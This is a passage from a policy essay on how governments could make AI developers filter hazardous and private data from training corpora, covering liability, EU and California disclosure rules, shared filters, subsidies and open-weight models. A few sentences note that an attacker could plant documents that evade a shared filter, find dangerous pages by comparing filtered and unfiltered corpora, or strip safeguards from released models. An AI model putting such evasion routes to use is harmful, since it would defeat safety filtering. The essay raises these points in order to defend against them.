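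The choice between liability and direct rules is less clear for private data. A developer can find out what its model has memorized much more easily than a regulator can, which favours liability. But most victims never learn of a leak, and thousands of lawsuits over small losses could cost more than the losses themselves. A rule could cover details that software recognizes reliably, such as bank and identity numbers, and leave harder cases to privacy law.

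With dangerous knowledge, the size of the possible harm matters most. In the earlier virology example, liability gave the developer only a tenth of the incentive it should have had, because the developer couldn't pay for a whole epidemic. A regulator can penalize a developer for failing to filter its data even if no disaster has happened, so the penalty doesn't have to match the cost of an epidemic. A rule also binds competitors, so neither rival in that example would lose customers to the other by filtering.

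The regulator could still choose a bad filter, since even Anthropic's researchers got worse results from a more expensive classifier. It would be safer to limit what information the finished model may contain and let developers decide how to meet the limit.

Liability works better when a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice. The user's family usually knows which model was involved and may have the conversation. The developer can often pay damages, and it knows more than any regulator about how to correct the model. A government could also combine liability with direct rules, using the rules to set a minimum standard and liability to give developers a reason to exceed it.

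### What the rules require now

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. They use an official template to list the main datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and any use of customers' data or machine-written text. They also describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content. A developer with a very weak filter could complete the template truthfully, and needn't mention dangerous virology material because it is mostly legal to own.

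A voluntary code of practice goes further for the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, including biological weapons, and keep them acceptably low. The chapter lists filtering the training data as one way to do this, but also lists refusal training and screening the model's answers, so a company can comply without filtering its training data.

Following the code doesn't guarantee compliance with the law either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that only official EU standards create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Commission hadn't yet asked anyone to write any for general-purpose models.

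California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. The summary must state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned them. A developer that didn't clean them can say so and still comply.

A second California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners ask whether a developer had used their work. Under the June 30, 2026 version in the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), the developer had 30 days to search its records and list any matches. If it didn't respond in time, the owner could sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual damage, whichever was greater. Each further day without a response counted as a new violation, though the developer had 30 days after a warning to correct the problem.

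The bill stalled on August 13, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026), and the legislative session ended that month. The bill would not have addressed hazards anyway, because it exempted any model trained only on copyrighted works the developer had licensed for that purpose, however dangerous those works were.

| Rule | What it asks of a developer | Does it require removing hazards? |
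|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Describe sources and any steps against illegal content | No |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Keep severe risks acceptably low | Only if the developer chooses filtering |
| AB 2013 | Publish a high-level summary | No |
| AB 412, which didn't pass | Tell owners which of their works it used | No |

Criminal law on images of child abuse is still the clearest legal reason to remove anything from training data. If the EU required filtering, lawsuits under its product liability directive would also become easier.

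### Can a developer say what it trained on?

Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called compliance with AB 412 "practically impossible" in a 2026 Techdirt article, *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible*. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works. Software companies can register code without showing it to the public, and forum posts rarely include ownership information. Mullin expects large companies to hire lawyers to deal with this and small developers to give up.

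Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said at a hearing recorded by CalMatters that it "merely provides the copyright holders with notice" that a developer has used their work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes a version of the bill dated the day after Mullin's article. That version required developers to answer requests but not to trace the owner of every page in advance.

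This reply deals with most of the objection. A developer that removes near-copies, as Reflection AI did for Beam, usually computes a short fingerprint of every document. If it keeps the fingerprints, it can check a new document against them with little computation. But the bill didn't require owners to supply a copy that a developer could train on, so an owner of unpublished code could have sent just a registration number, which would have left the developer with nothing to compare.

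Hazards would be easier to handle in this respect, because a regulator could supply fingerprints of the documents it was worried about. The developer would report which of them it had found without showing anyone the rest of its corpus. Publishing the whole corpus would be worse, because it would make the dangerous documents easier to find.

### What claimants and insurers could do with the answers

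Disclosure could help Maria, the woman infected by a man who used an AI model, because she would know what the developer had left undone. If most of its competitors reported filtering out dangerous biology, she could argue that such filtering was normal practice. The developer would also take a risk by claiming to use a filter it had switched off.

Even a small improvement in victims' chances of compensation could lead a developer to filter its data. In the earlier example of frequent, moderate harms, a developer that pays for only 2% of the harm doesn't filter. If disclosure raises that share to 4%, the basic filter lowers the developer's total cost from $8 million to $7 million, so the developer uses it.

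How useful disclosure is depends on what developers have to report. The share of documents removed would mislead an insurer. *Deep Ignorance* tested a keyword filter that removed far more documents than the version with a classifier but worked about as well. An insurer would learn more from the finished model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge and from the filter's error rate on a standard set of documents.

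An independent party would have to check these figures. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has joined Connecticut and Virginia in creating a framework for independent AI audits. An auditor could confirm a filter's results without publishing the corpus, but only if the audit covered training data.

### Why disclosure can stop developers from looking

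A company that has to publish whatever it finds may prefer not to search. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, they publish only good news. Customers become suspicious of silence, but can't tell whether a silent company found a problem or never looked.

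Suppose a developer can search its corpus for $200,000 and is equally likely to find good or bad news. Publishing good news would earn it $1 million in extra profit, publishing bad news would cost it $1 million, and silence would cost it $300,000. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer will search, because searching and publishing only good news brings an expected gain of $150,000 after paying for the search, while not searching loses $300,000.

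Now suppose the law requires the developer to publish the result. Customers then have less reason to suspect a company that says nothing, because it would have had to disclose any problem it found, so the developer loses nothing by staying silent. The possible gain and loss from searching cancel out, but the search still costs $200,000, so the developer doesn't search.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. When disclosure is compulsory, customers learn more of what companies know about a product's risks, but companies find out less about those risks. The result also holds under negligence liability. Under strict liability, the choice makes no difference in their model, because customers know they will be compensated and don't care about the risk.

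Their model concerns harm to customers, but many hazards in a corpus hurt outsiders, and a customer may not mind if an AI model can supply dangerous information about viruses. In such cases, the developer's main reason not to check its data would be that the results could help someone sue. Strict liability would weaken that reason, because the developer would owe damages whether or not it had known about the hazard.

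One solution is to require developers to search for hazards as well as report them. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure would do no damage if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Similarly, a developer required to scan for dangerous biology could still ignore chemistry. Still, running a specified scan is a fairly simple duty, and a regulator could add subjects as researchers built filters for them.

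### Paying for filters

A published filter is what economists call a public good, because one developer's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. In the earlier example, no developer would pay $30 million for a better classifier that saved it only $5 million, even though ten developers could use the classifier. A government could pay for it instead.

Developers already use free tools of this kind, such as the German phone model's public blocklist and the lists LAION used to clean its image index. In the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities agreed by contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for shared filters for weapons-related material and images of child abuse. For the images, they think the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacles are standardization and adoption.

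A developer that expects to lose customers by filtering its data won't do it just because the filter is free. A free filter would reduce the cost of filtering out virology from $20.5 million to about $20 million, which is still four times what the developer would save in liability. A shared filter's mistakes also affect everyone who relies on it, and someone planting documents could keep rewriting them until they passed.

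The law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel proposed tax credits for AI safety work in 2024. A credit would suit research better than it would suit the virology filter. The filter costs $20.5 million and saves $5 million, so the government would have to pay at least $15.5 million to close the gap. That is 31 times what the developer spends on filtering, and a credit that covers only part of a company's spending could not be that large.

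A credit would have to cover more than 83% of the cost of the $30 million classifier before a single developer would go ahead. Companies might also claim the credit for quality filtering they already do, and a company without taxable profit would get nothing unless the government paid the credit in cash. A grant that required the developer to publish the result would be simpler.

### Who should hold the list?

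A shared filter needs examples of dangerous documents, and a collection of the best examples would be useful to an attacker. Replacing the documents with fingerprints gives only limited protection, because anyone can download Common Crawl, compute fingerprints of its pages and see which ones match.

Publishing a filtered corpus creates the same problem. If the original is still available, comparing the two versions reveals which pages the filter removed. An imprecise filter reveals less, because most of the pages it removes are harmless. An attacker could also use a public classifier to search a web crawl. Running one like the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost a few thousand dollars, but the attacker would still have to work out which of the flagged pages mattered.

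A better arrangement might follow the one for abuse images, in which approved organizations hold the lists and companies check their files against them. For dangerous biology, a similar body could let vetted developers submit fingerprints of their documents and tell them which ones to remove. It would have to limit queries, or a dishonest user could reconstruct the list.

I would have an independent body with a narrow legal remit keep the list of things that models mustn't learn, and let outside scientists with security clearance review what it adds. Security agencies know most about the threats, but a secret government list could easily grow to include politically awkward material. An industry body would know more about training models, but its members would have a reason to keep the list short.

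### Developers beyond reach

A rule that binds only domestic companies may do little more than delay an attacker. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that on December 3 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap for hacking. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate a gap of three to 12 months, depending on the ability.

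These gaps measure what models can do, so they don't show how long a particular piece of dangerous knowledge would stay unavailable. If American companies filtered out virology and a foreign open-weight developer didn't, the foreign model could soon be more dangerous despite being weaker overall.

A developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and that one person can strip out its safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others. They recommend stricter limits before release than a closed model would need. One of the two organizations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so stricter limits have some support among the developers that a Western rule would struggle to reach.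 But the framework is voluntary, as was Moonshot's decision to filter hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that careful selection of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after a model is released. Filtering training data is therefore most valuable for the models that a national regulator has the least power over.

A government could bar foreign companies from selling access to a model unless they proved they had screened its training data. This would work on companies that wanted the country's customers, but it would do little about models that companies gave away, since anyone could download a copy from abroad.

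The government could make download sites and cloud companies refuse to host models that hadn't passed a test for dangerous knowledge. That would keep most businesses away from those models, so a developer that wanted business users would have a reason to clean its training data. A determined attacker could still get the file elsewhere, since even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive.

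Running such a model is harder than copying it. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise, which limits their misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. Many users would have to rent chips, so a rule on cloud companies could stop some people who already had a copy. But changing the parameters slightly would defeat a simple fingerprint check, and cloud companies would have to inspect what their customers were running. Smaller models fit on a personal computer, where neither rule would apply.

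Hosting rules would also hurt defenders, researchers and companies that build on foreign models. A startup, for example, can't show how a Chinese company screened the training data. Testing the finished model would be fairer, and the government could pay for one test whose result would apply to every unaltered copy.

The EU presumes that a model belongs in its most strictly regulated category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/440 of that. The threshold spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it would miss a small model trained entirely on virology. A separate rule could cover the few most dangerous kinds of data regardless of the model's size.

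Most small developers start from public collections such as FineWeb instead of crawling the web themselves, so a government could reach many of them by paying to filter those collections. Removing dangerous biology from a collection of 15 trillion tokens would cost only about $200,000, and developers who used the filtered version wouldn't have to do any extra work.
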